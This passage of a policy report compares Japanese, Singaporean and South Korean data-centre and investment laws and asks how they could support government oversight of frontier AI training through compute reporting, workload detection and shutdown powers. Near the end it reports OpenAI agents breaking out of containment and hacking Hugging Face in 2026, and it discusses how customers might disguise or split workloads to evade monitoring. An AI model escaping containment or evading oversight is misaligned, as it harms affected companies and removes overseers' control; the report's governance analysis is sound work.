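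| A high-risk investor buys 60% of a Singaporean company that owns 2% of the operator | Generally no notification | Probably advance notification |
| A foreign AI developer rents the operator's machines for a year | Not an investment | Not an investment |

The reform also gives a firmer legal basis to the promises that investors already make in return for approval. Investors currently have to withdraw their notification and file it again, in most cases, to add these promises, but the reform will let them amend the original. If an investor later breaks a promise, the government can order it to sell its shares. An investor that wants to change its promises after the deal will have to notify the government again.

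The Japanese government could therefore approve a foreign purchase of a cloud provider on condition that the new owner reported large AI customers, if it could link the condition to national security. British ministers have a similar power, but Japan's would apply to much smaller stakes, though a buyer of 2% may not be able to make the company report those customers.

Two other changes should make evasion harder. The finance ministry and the ministry responsible for the industry will have to consult the prime minister, the foreign minister and other relevant agencies before some decisions, as they already do informally. Some Japanese companies and individuals with close ties to a foreign investor will also count as foreign investors. This second change is meant to apply only where the foreign investor is high-risk, a term the government has not yet defined.

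### Telling the government about important computers

The Diet passed the Cyber Response Capabilities Enhancement Act in May 2025. Since 1 October 2026, designated infrastructure operators have had to notify the government of covered computer systems and report certain cyber incidents, according to Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026). They have six months to notify the government of systems they already had, so the initial list should be complete around the end of March 2027.

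Operators designated under ESPA must report computers whose security failure could affect their core systems, identifying the product and its manufacturer, among other details. If a server model turns out to have a serious flaw, officials can look up which power companies and banks use it and warn them. The government can also require the supplier to provide information about the flaw and take measures to prevent damage, according to Chambers.

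The list will therefore contain the bank's core system but not the AI cluster in the next hall, unless an essential service depends on that cluster. A data centre operator has no duty to list its tenants' machines. It might still have to deal with the government in an emergency, because the new laws also allow officials to access attackers' servers and neutralise the threat. Recorded Future warns hosting companies that the government may act against malicious systems on their infrastructure.

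This power might apply to an AI agent that was attacking a Japanese power company from rented servers, although the legislation was written for human attackers. Officials could then disable the machines involved, which the ESPA review does not let them do. But they can use the power only against a cyber threat, so it would not cover a training run that harms nobody's network. Separate powers to collect and use communications data start on 23 November 2027.

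### A training site in Hokkaido

Suppose an American AI developer sets up a Japanese subsidiary, builds a 100 MW data centre in Hokkaido and fills it with 50,000 Blackwell-class chips to train its own models. Under the earlier assumptions, the site could complete a 10^26-operation training run in about 23 days.

The Japanese government would probably hear about a foreign developer before construction. Founding a subsidiary means acquiring unlisted shares, so the developer would have to notify under FEFTA if the business counted as software or information processing. That is better than the UK's position, where a foreign company building on its own land may have nothing to notify. But FEFTA would not give the government a full list of data centres, because a Japanese developer building an identical one would not file. Neither ESPA nor the cyber defence law would require either company to report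 the location, the power supply or the number of chips.

Officials would know a good deal about who controls the American company's site, because they review the foreign investor and can attach conditions. Once the FEFTA reform takes effect, they would also learn of many later sales of the parent company. For a Japanese owner, they would have to rely on ordinary company records. If the site's owner supplied a designated bank, the bank's filing would list the owner's directors and main shareholders.

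Even with these laws, the government would not routinely learn which models the developer was training. If the developer rented a subsidised cluster from Sakura Internet instead, METI would know a great deal about the cluster and its funding, but Sakura's annual report would not have to name the developer. METI could ask for more information in return for future subsidies, and a company seeking ¥50 billion would have reason to agree. This is probably the easiest way for Japan to learn about AI workloads without a new law, but it would work only for companies that want public money.

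The government could block or restrict the investment at the start. After the reform, it could also order the developer to sell its shares if the developer broke agreed conditions. It could tell a bank to stop using the developer's systems, and it could disable machines involved in a cyberattack. But these laws would give it no general power to order the owner of the Hokkaido site to halt a training run on the grounds that the resulting model might be dangerous.

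## Licences in Singapore and disaster duties in South Korea

Singapore and South Korea both regulate large data centres directly. Singapore will soon require operators to hold a licence to run a data centre above a certain size. South Korea doesn't require such a licence, but it imposes disaster-planning duties on operators that are large enough.

South Korea has had a mutual defence treaty with the United States since 1953. Singapore has no such treaty, though it is a close security partner of the United States and has a defence arrangement with the UK and Australia. It is included in the comparison because it has gone furthest, by licensing data centres, which the UK, Australia and Japan do not do.

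### The outages behind Singapore's law

Singapore has more than 1.6 GW of data centre capacity at about 70 sites, not far short of the UK's total. *New Digital Infrastructure Bill To Strengthen The Foundations For Singapore's Digital Economy* (2026), a statement from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), lists three failures that led to the law. In February 2023 a power surge tripped a data centre's cooling and interrupted cloud services for several hours. That October another cooling failure disrupted major banks for more than 12 hours, and 2.5 million payments and cash machine transactions failed. A fire at a third site in September 2024 affected online shops and other platforms.

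Singapore had already amended its Cybersecurity Act in 2024 to place cyber security duties on major providers of data centre and cloud services, which it calls "foundational digital infrastructure". That law would have done little about overheating or fire. The government issued voluntary guidelines on these wider risks in February 2025. But Tan Kiat How, the minister in charge of the new law, told MPs that voluntary measures could not ensure consistent results (AsiaOne, *Digital Infrastructure Bill gives businesses certainty for long-term investments*, 2026). He had argued in February 2026 that leaving the matter to commercial contracts would be "irresponsible", because failures could harm the wider economy and national security (Singapore Law Watch).

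Singapore's Parliament passed the Digital Infrastructure Bill on 7 October 2026 with the support of all MPs. It takes effect on a date the minister chooses, and operators will need licences by mid-2027, according to *Data centre operators seek adequate time to meet green targets* (Lee, 2026). Existing operators can keep running for six months after the licensing rules start, or longer if they are waiting for a decision on their application.

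### Who needs a licence

Singapore's *Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026), as introduced in Parliament in September, creates two licences. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) is the regulator for both.

| | Data centre licence | Security and resilience licence |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | 3 MW or more, including private sites | 10 MW or more, if the site serves other organisations |
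| Cloud providers | Not covered as such | At least S$100 million a year from users in Singapore, averaged over three years |
| Main duties | Energy efficiency, annual reports, reports of ownership changes | Security, recovery plans, incident reports |
| Main exclusions | Government sites, university research sites, some telecoms and energy sites | Enterprise data centres, finished software sold online |

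The megawatt figures refer to critical IT load, Singapore's term for rated IT load. About two-thirds of the 70 data centres will need both licences.

In Singapore, an AI developer that trains models in its own building needs the data centre licence if the site is 3 MW or more. A 9.9 MW private cluster would therefore need a licence there, although it would fall below the UK's 10 MW threshold for enterprise sites. Under the assumptions used for the UK thresholds, a site just under 3 MW could hold about 1,500 Blackwell-class chips and complete a training run of 10^25 operations in 77 days. A university's research cluster does not need a data centre licence, whatever its size.

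The security licence has a less obvious gap. It covers a service only if the service passes the size test and its loss would probably disrupt a large number of businesses or organisations. A 20 MW colocation site full of bank servers clearly qualifies, but if the site's only tenant trains AI models, the operator could argue that an outage would harm only one company.

The cloud test also counts only revenue from users in Singapore. A provider that rented all its chips to developers abroad could earn S$500 million a year without reaching the threshold, although its data centre would still need the 3 MW licence if it was large enough.

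### Conditions, promises and fines

Holders of the security licence must protect their services against physical and cyber threats, make interruptions less likely, prepare to recover from them, and report certain incidents to IMDA. Regulations and codes of practice will set the deadlines and technical standards.

The main energy condition concerns power usage effectiveness, which is a site's total electricity use divided by the amount its computing equipment uses, so a perfect score is 1. IMDA has not set the general limit, but it required 1.25 from the winners of new capacity in August 2026, down from 1.3 in 2023. A site at 1.25 that supplies 10 MW to its computers draws 12.5 MW in total.

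Singapore rations new data centre capacity because land, power and water are scarce. Companies compete for it partly by promising investment, jobs or research, and IMDA can now make those promises licence conditions. If a company is accused of breaking them, IMDA will consult the Economic Development Board, the government's investment agency. The ministry says these conditions generally won't apply to existing data centres. Four operators won 200 MW of capacity in August, enough for about 100,000 Blackwell-class chips.

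A licensee that breaches its duties or licence conditions faces a penalty of up to S$1 million or 10% of its annual turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher. The fine for operating without a licence is much lower, at up to S$100,000 plus S$10,000 for each day the offence continues after conviction. A colocation company would also lose customers if it operated illegally, but that risk wouldn't deter a developer with a private training site, which has no tenants.

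### Whether a licence could cover AI workloads

The Bill does not require operators to report customers, AI chips or workloads. However, IMDA may impose "any conditions that the Authority may determine" on every licensee or on just one. It can change the conditions later, normally after giving the operator at least 28 days to comment. On the wording alone, IMDA could require operators to report every tenant that uses more than 1 MW for AI training.

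IMDA could then require the operator to hand over documents to check compliance, even if a customer contract made them confidential. This is a considerable advantage over a voluntary scheme. But the government presented the law as a measure for security, resilience and sustainability, and an operator could challenge a condition that served none of these purposes. A condition would be easier to defend if officials could link it to national security, which is an express ground for refusing a licence.

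Another limit is that a colocation operator would still have to ask a tenant what its machines were doing. MDDI's *Public Consultation on the Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026) says the security requirements will not cover customer-owned equipment outside the operator's control.

The government may be able to use the energy rules to learn about the chips. The Bill lets IMDA set efficiency standards for computing equipment, even if a customer installed it, and operators would need an inventory of the machines to comply. Operators objected that they often do not control their customers' equipment. The ministry agreed not to impose such standards at first, but it is encouraging operators to ask customers about their equipment and replacement plans.

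Checking economic promises could also give IMDA some information about how chips are used. If an operator won capacity by promising to reserve a quarter of its chips for local research, IMDA would need usage records to confirm that it had done so.

### Refusal, suspension and emergency orders

IMDA can refuse either licence on public interest or national security grounds. It can also suspend a licence for up to a year, or revoke it, if continued operation is "undesirable in the public interest". As written, these grounds are broad enough to cover a dangerous AI project.

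A suspension order cannot take effect until at least 14 days after IMDA serves it. In that time, a 100 MW site with 50,000 Blackwell-class chips could perform about 6 × 10^25 operations. In less serious cases, IMDA can instead reduce the IT load at which a data centre may operate. The 14-day delay does not apply to that order, although the operator must still have a chance to respond. Cutting a training site's load from 100 MW to 10 MW would slow its work by about 90% without closing it.

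In an emergency, the minister can order any person or organisation to take measures or hand over information, including real-time data from computers. Refusal can lead to up to ten years in prison. But the emergency must arise from a threat to the continuous provision of a major data centre or cloud service, so an AI agent disabling a cloud provider would meet the test but an ordinary training run would not.

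An operator can ask IMDA to reconsider most licensing decisions and then appeal to the minister, whose decision is final. The operator must normally comply with IMDA's decision in the meantime.

### What operators and MPs objected to

The consultation in July drew 25 responses. Most respondents supported the aims but worried about older buildings, overlapping rules and paperwork. Digital Realty, an American company with three data centres in Singapore, wanted time to assess its sites and upgrade them without disrupting customers. Two of its sites score close to 1.3 for energy efficiency, and the third, opened in 2011, scores worse. The government promised transition time and further consultation before it sets the limits.

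Companies subject to both the 2024 cyber security rules and the new law feared having to report the same incident twice. Where the requirements are similar, they will report only to IMDA, which will pass the information to the Cyber Security Agency.

Some respondents also thought the ownership rule was too strict. A data centre licensee must tell IMDA within seven days of learning that someone has acquired or given up a stake of 5% or more, counting associates' holdings. It must also report anyone who gains the power to determine its policy without owning shares. Operators argued that a passive fund with 5% may have no influence over a site. The ministry kept the threshold, saying it was common in banking, telecoms and energy, but offered simpler reporting for changes that do not affect control.

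In Parliament, several MPs asked whether the law would drive investment to neighbouring countries. Tan replied that clear rules gave businesses certainty and that Singapore did not want every possible megawatt (Lee, 2026, *Major data centres, cloud providers could be fined up to $1m*). The MPs' concern is reasonable for an operator facing an expensive upgrade, but less convincing for new sites, where the government allocates limited capacity and can choose among applicants.

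### The Kakao fire and South Korea's disaster duties

On 15 October 2022 a battery fire broke out at a data centre in Pangyo, south of Seoul, run by the IT company SK C&C. The loss of power took down about 32,000 servers belonging to Kakao, whose messaging app most South Koreans use. Payments, taxi bookings and other services also failed, and Kakao took 127.5 hours to restore everything. Kakao had copies of much of its data elsewhere but had not properly duplicated the tools its engineers needed to switch to them.

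The National Assembly responded that December by amending three laws, with effect from July 2023. The most important change brought large data centre operators and online services under the Framework Act on Broadcasting Communications Development, which already required telephone companies and broadcasters to plan for disasters.

The size thresholds are high. A data centre must have at least 22,500 square metres of computer room floor or 40 MW of incoming electrical capacity. An online service must average at least 10 million users a day in South Korea or account for at least 2% of the country's internet traffic. Kakao therefore has duties as an online service, even when it rents space in someone else's building.

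The 40 MW figure includes electricity for cooling, so it cannot be compared directly with Singapore's or the UK's thresholds. If cooling and other overheads add 30% to a site's computing load, 40 MW supports about 31 MW of computers, enough for about 15,000 Blackwell-class chips. These could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 11 weeks.

Covered companies must prepare disaster management plans, following guidance from the Ministry of Science and ICT. The plans cover matters such as backup power, spreading important systems across sites and restoring service. The ministry can check whether companies carry out the plans and can order improvements. If a disaster interrupts service, the operator must report to the ministry the interruption, its cause and the recovery measures. The Network Act, another of the amended laws, separately requires physical protection at data centres,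 including many below 40 MW.

Internet companies had helped to defeat a 2020 attempt to include data centres in the disaster regime. They objected that the Network Act already regulated the same buildings and that government oversight could expose business secrets. The Kakao fire badly weakened the first objection, because the existing rules had not prevented a five-day failure. The government limited the new planning duties to large companies, which spared smaller operators the cost but also exempted medium-sized training sites.

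On 26 September 2025 a battery fire at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, a state data centre, took 709 government systems offline and destroyed 858 terabytes of civil servants' files that had no outside backup. The planning duties introduced after the Kakao fire applied to private companies, and the state had not taken the precautions it required of Kakao. The response to the second fire dealt mainly with government systems, through measures such as better backups and greater use of private clouds. It did not add a licence requirement for private data centres to the disaster rules.

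### Permission or automatic duties

Suppose a company plans a 100 MW data centre to train AI models. In Singapore, it must persuade IMDA to grant a licence, and officials can ask about the owners, the energy supply and the value of the project before the machines start. They can refuse even if the building is safe. In South Korea, the disaster rules give officials no such choice. They may have to work out whether the company meets the size and service tests, but if it does, the law tells it to prepare for disasters and lets it carry on. (A separate 2024 electricity law introduced a grid impact assessment for users that need 10 MW or more, so a project can still fail for lack of power.)

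Automatic duties are quicker and more predictable than licensing. An operator can read the threshold to see whether the duties apply, and officials do not have to judge which businesses should be allowed to operate. Automatic duties also avoid the risk that a regulator favours well-connected applicants, which is a real concern because Singapore can award scarce capacity without a competition.

A licence gives the government much more influence before a site opens than after banks and hospitals depend on the site, because revoking the licence would then cause the outage that the law exists to prevent. This is less of a problem for a private training site, so the threat of suspension is more credible there.

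| | Singapore | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the facilities? | IMDA will know the power limit of each licensed site from 3 MW, but not automatically its AI chips | The ministry knows of large operators and their disaster plans, with no general count of AI chips |
| Who controls them? | Operators report 5% stakes and indirect controllers | The disaster rules identify operators but do not trace their shareholders |
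| Who uses them, and for what? | No standing duty to report, though a licence condition might require it | No duty under the disaster rules to report tenants' AI workloads |
| Can the government step in? | It can refuse, suspend or revoke a licence, or cut the permitted IT load | It can order better precautions, but not halt a training run because the model might be dangerous |

Singapore's ownership reports start at a 5% stake, compared with the 10% that normally triggers a filing on Australia's register. However, the reports are made after the change, and the Bill does not require IMDA to approve a new shareholder. The Bill also lets IMDA share information with a foreign government under an agreement between the two countries, if disclosure is unlikely to harm the public interest. An ally wanting to compare records of large AI sites could therefore ask Singapore for such an agreement.

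South Korea has two further rules that partly fill the gaps in its disaster law. Under the Network Act, a colocation operator can suspend service to a customer whose systems threaten to cause serious disruption to others, if its terms of service allow this. It can also do so at the ministry's request after a serious cyber incident. The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, places safety duties on developers of certain models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Developers know their own models, but Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models took fewer operations than that to train.

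## What it would take to use these laws to oversee AI training

None of the laws covered so far requires cloud providers or data centre operators to tell the government which customers are training large AI models. Researchers have been designing such a requirement since 2023, mostly for the United States. Cloud providers already hold much of the information they would have to report, because they use it for billing.

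### From bank checks to compute reports

US banks must identify their customers, find out who ultimately owns them and report suspicious activity. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed similar duties for companies that rent out computing power. They wanted to close a gap in US export controls, which stopped Chinese companies from buying the best AI chips but let them rent the same chips remotely. They also pointed out that a provider can suspend a customer's access at any time, whereas nobody can recall an exported chip.

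The duties would begin at a set total number of operations, which Egan and Heim suggested should initially be around the number used to train GPT-4. A customer approaching that total would have to supply proof of incorporation, the names of its directors and ultimate owners, and a general description of its project. The provider would check these details against official registers and watch for usage that did not fit the description. It would report customers that matched a "high-risk" profile, for example because the source of their money was unclear.

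The history of the banking rules suggests that penalties matter. US regulators did not enforce the reporting duty between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied until the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Reporting then rose sharply, but some customers began splitting large transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit.

*Governing Through the Cloud*, a 2024 paper by Heim, Egan and six co-authors, sets out a broader plan that gives compute providers four roles. As securers, they would protect model weights from theft. As record keepers, they would record who used how much computing power. As verifiers, they would check that a customer's account of its work matched the data from the machines. As enforcers, they would restrict or cut off customers that broke the rules. Infrastructure laws already cover part of the first role, since the UK's Cyber Bill and Australia's SOCI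 Act require security measures, but do very little about the other three.

In early 2024, the US Department of Commerce took a step towards record keeping by proposing that American providers verify the identity of foreign customers. Later proposals go further. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that providers log all use of their machines under a verified identity, refuse large amounts of compute to anyone unverified, and open their records to inspectors. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) makes a narrower and more precise proposal, under which cloud providers would report each customer's total compute twice a year to the US export control agency or to accredited auditors, with billing records as evidence.

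There seems to be no equally detailed proposal for the UK. Even Lord Clement-Jones's amendment on inspecting frontier developers would not have required cloud providers to report their customers. Australia's planned law on large data centres and Japan's possible supervision of cloud operators could both include such a requirement, but neither government has announced one.

### What a cloud provider can see

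*Governing Through the Cloud* draws on interviews with six commercial providers and on published privacy policies. The table sets out what it found.

| Information | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details | Yes | Often |
| Type and number of chips, hours rented | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power use, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
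| How hard each chip and its memory are working | Some providers do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code, training data, model settings | Normally no | Already hidden |

The provider can estimate a customer's compute from the chips and hours on the bill. A customer who rents 10,000 Blackwell-class chips for 60 days and runs them at 40% utilisation performs about 5.2 × 10^25 operations. A provider that does not measure utilisation can assume 100% and report a ceiling of 1.3 × 10^26 operations.

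The same total could come from training one large model, training fifty small ones or answering users' questions. The pattern of activity helps distinguish these uses, because a large training run keeps thousands of chips steadily busy for weeks, with heavy traffic between the machines and little to or from the internet. In research tests, software that looked for such patterns distinguished AI workloads across ten model designs with 95% accuracy.

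In commercial use, 95% accuracy may be too low. Suppose a provider hosts 2,000 large workloads a year, of which 20 are frontier training runs, and its software misclassifies 5% of each kind. It would catch 19 of the 20 but also flag 99 other workloads, so about five out of six reports to the regulator would be false alarms. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that nobody has systematically tested these methods against customers who disguise their work. Power data alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation.

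A colocation operator has even less information, though it may see the volume of outside traffic if it supplies the network connection. It could reasonably guess that a hall drawing a steady 20 MW for two months was training a model, but it could not estimate the number of operations without asking the tenant which chips it uses.

Neither kind of company can normally tell whether a model in training is a chatbot or a tool for designing viruses. Confidential computing, which uses special hardware, may eventually let a customer prove certain facts about a workload without revealing the code or data, but it needs more development before it could support this kind of check.

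### Four additions to an infrastructure law

The law would first have to require providers to identify their large customers and those customers' owners. In a building like the Slough data centre, the operator has no contract with the AI developer, so each company in the chain would have to identify the next. Egan and Heim's checklist includes anyone to whom the customer sublets the computing power.

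A developer with its own data centre has no outside provider to report on it. Egan and Heim left open whether to include such companies, but *Governing Through the Cloud* would include them, so that a developer could not avoid the scheme by calling its use internal. Many of the largest clusters are used by the companies that own them. These companies would have to report on themselves, and the government would lose the independent reporting that makes the cloud scheme attractive.

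The second addition is a reporting threshold for large workloads. If it were set at 10^25 operations per customer in each half-year, a customer running about 640 Blackwell-class chips continuously would reach it, so many companies that only run chatbots would have to report. A higher threshold would exempt them but miss smaller training runs.

Timing is a problem too. A customer with 10,000 chips could perform 10^25 operations in 12 days, so a twice-yearly report might reach officials more than five months after training ended. The law could instead require providers to notify officials when a customer reserves more than a set number of AI chips. Egan and Heim note that contracts often state the amount of compute in advance, so providers would usually have the information in time.

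Customers could still split their work between providers, as bank customers did. A developer that rented 2 × 10^24 operations from each of five providers would use 10^25 in total but stay well below that threshold at each one. Egan and Heim wanted providers to share information to catch this, but competition law may restrict what rivals can tell one another. It would probably be simpler for every provider to report to the regulator from a lower threshold, such as 10^24, and for the regulator to add up the figures.

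A law that required reports only after an incident would avoid most of this paperwork, but it might miss serious events. In 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold in its AI safety law (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

Third, the regulator would need a way to check the reports without reading customers' data. The customer could declare its large workloads, the provider could supply measurements, and the regulator could compare the two. If the customer with 10,000 chips declared training runs totalling 6 × 10^24 operations but the provider had measured 5.2 × 10^25, the regulator would ask what the rest was for. It could also make occasional spot checks, much as tax authorities audit a small share of returns.

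Checking a developer's private site would require people inside the company. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to its own risk assessment teams'. This is a useful model, but a company can withdraw access it has granted voluntarily, which it could not do to a government inspector.

The fourth addition is legal permission to use infrastructure filings for AI oversight. In the UK and Australia, the rules on sharing information that officials already hold are fairly generous, so the main difficulty would be collecting facts about training. An amendment would therefore have to let officials demand information for AI oversight, name the body that receives it and limit how else the information can be used. In Singapore, a licence condition might be enough.

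### Better algorithms and smaller training runs

Even a well-drafted amendment would face serious objections, the most damaging of which is algorithmic progress. Kaplan writes that it has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models took under 10^26 operations to train. That count includes the later stages of training as well as the first, so it does not leave out a large stage that would raise the totals.

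The disclosure prompted an argument on the forum LessWrong. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called it really bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute, because clusters too small to monitor could become dangerous sooner. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depended on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities required. Nesov guessed that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 had taken 3 × 10^26 operations, and that methods new in 2026 would cut the requirement about threefold. By those estimates, matching that model would still take 10^26 operations, and a stronger one would take more.

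Nesov's reply is good for 2026 but weakens quickly if training methods keep improving. If they improve threefold every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3.7 × 10^24 after three years. A 10 MW site with today's Blackwell-class chips could then train it in under nine days, and a 1 MW site could do so in 86 days.

Lawmakers could lower the threshold to keep up, but they would soon be regulating ordinary businesses. According to UK government evidence on compute, 165 new models were trained with more than 10^23 operations in 2024, up from 30 in 2022.

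Efficiency gains reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability, but leading developers also use them to build stronger models, so new dangerous capabilities will probably appear first among the biggest users of compute. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. With reports, a government would know which companies to watch and have some time before others caught up. A threshold based on a company's total compute over a year would also be more robust than one based on a single run, because it would include the experiments that produce better algorithms.

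Some researchers would rather measure the models. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and that a staff member at the evaluation group METR thought this was better than using compute alone. But pretraining loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that later teaches a model to write code or solve science problems.

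Algorithmic progress therefore reduces what regulators can learn from compute reports. For some years the reports can show which developers are leading, but not that nobody has trained a dangerous model. The approach will eventually fail for any given capability, when the compute needed for it falls to the level of everyday commercial use.

### Training in another country

A developer can avoid British reporting rules by training its model in another country, for example in Texas. *UK Sovereign AI Push Runs Into Its Own Energy Policy*, published by Compare the Cloud, describes AI infrastructure as economically mobile and notes that data centres do not qualify for a British scheme that helps energy-intensive industries with electricity costs. The leading American developers already have other reasons to train mainly outside the UK.

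Reporting duties alone would probably not drive many companies away. A 100 MW site running at full load, with another 25 MW for cooling and other overheads, uses about 1.1 million megawatt-hours a year. An electricity price difference of £10 per megawatt-hour would cost its owner £11 million a year, while ten compliance staff at £100,000 each would cost £1 million. A legal power to halt training would be a bigger deterrent, because a developer could lose months of work. A company set on avoiding scrutiny would leave over either measure.

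*Governing Through the Cloud* accepts that its scheme depends on many countries adopting it. An agreement among the United States, the UK, Japan, Australia and Singapore would leave developers far fewer attractive places to go to avoid the rules, and matching rules would let regulators add up a developer's compute across countries. The United States would have to join because so many frontier developers and cloud providers are American.

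This objection means that a single country acting alone could not oversee frontier training in general. The UK could still learn about the clusters on its own territory, which would matter more if many training sites were built in the AI Growth Zones. It would also have records to exchange with other governments.

### Customers' secrets

Rivals can use the size and timing of a training run to estimate when a new model will appear. Developers treat such information as valuable. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's loss figures gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood, though OpenAI published them anyway. A central list of the largest AI clusters and their customers would also be an obvious target for foreign spies.

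Privacy law may also be an obstacle. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites a think tank's view that requiring cloud providers to check their customers is incompatible with other rules, such as privacy rules. That seems too strong for large training runs, because the customers are companies, and European data protection law restricts information about companies much less than information about individuals. That law would still apply to the directors' dates of birth and home addresses on Egan and Heim's list, so a regulator should ask for those only if it has a use for them.

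Google, Microsoft and Amazon develop AI models as well as renting out machines, so a smaller developer that had to describe its next training run to its cloud provider might be informing a competitor. The developer could instead send its declaration straight to the regulator, while the provider sent only measurements it already had. Providers could also keep the detailed logs and hand over only totals unless officials had grounds to ask for more.

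These precautions would not remove the risk of a leak, but banks and tax authorities manage similar risks with information at least as sensitive. The objection is a good reason to collect less information and protect it better. It would be much stronger if officials wanted to monitor finished models in use, because they might have to look at what customers were asking. Unusually heavy use also may not stand out clearly enough to justify a closer look.

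### American providers and American law

Foreign companies may own as much as 80% of the UK's data centre capacity, and the largest cloud providers are American. Egan and Heim regarded the concentration of these providers in the United States as an advantage, because the US government could reach much of the world's rented compute by regulating its own companies. For the British, Australian and Japanese governments, it is a weakness. US law might forbid an American provider to hand over customer records that the UK demanded. The US government could also use its powers over American companies' data to obtain any new records that a provider created for the UK.

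A foreign company with servers in Slough has to obey British law there. The Cyber Bill would already cover foreign providers, and foreign banks routinely report to regulators in the countries where they operate. Microsoft has called for know-your-customer checks on computing power, so at least one of the largest providers might not resist the principle. British law could limit what US authorities could obtain by requiring providers to keep few records beyond those they already need for billing.

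American opposition would do little to weaken reporting duties, but it would make an order to stop work much harder to enforce, and the threat of one much less credible. If ministers told an American cloud provider to suspend an American developer's training run and the White House told it to continue, the UK could cut the power to the building. But the same provider might also host systems for British hospitals and government departments, which gives both sides a reason to avoid a confrontation.

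### Shutdown powers in a law against outages

The UK government has justified the Cyber Bill's data centre duties by calling the sites "critical to keeping the UK running". It lists AI development among the services that make them critical, as quoted in BCLP's *If you build it will they come*. A minister who used the same law to halt a training run would interrupt an activity the law was meant to protect.

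The conflict would also affect the regulator's ordinary work. Ofcom will depend on operators to promptly report near misses and admit weaknesses. Operators may be less open with an authority that could order them to disconnect their most profitable tenant.

A cloud provider can suspend one customer's account without interrupting the other customers in the building, and *Governing Through the Cloud* rates this as highly feasible because providers already do it. Suspending an account is much cruder than stopping a particular model, because a developer that used one account to train a new model and run a medical service would lose both. Providers cannot currently stop a particular model without seeing the customer's code or data.

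Singapore already has a single statute that contains both resilience duties and a power to suspend a data centre in the public interest, so the combination is legally possible. But a government can also direct the order at the developer, which knows which job to stop and can save its work first. On 18 November 2026 California published recommendations that would require AI companies to develop verified protocols for shutting down their own models and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

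If a developer refused an order, its cloud provider would have to suspend the developer's account. This would require an AI statute with its own grounds for intervention, a regulator that understands models, and a right of appeal. Duties to prevent outages cannot provide the legal basis for a general shutdown power, but an infrastructure regulator's records could still be used to find the provider that can carry out the order.
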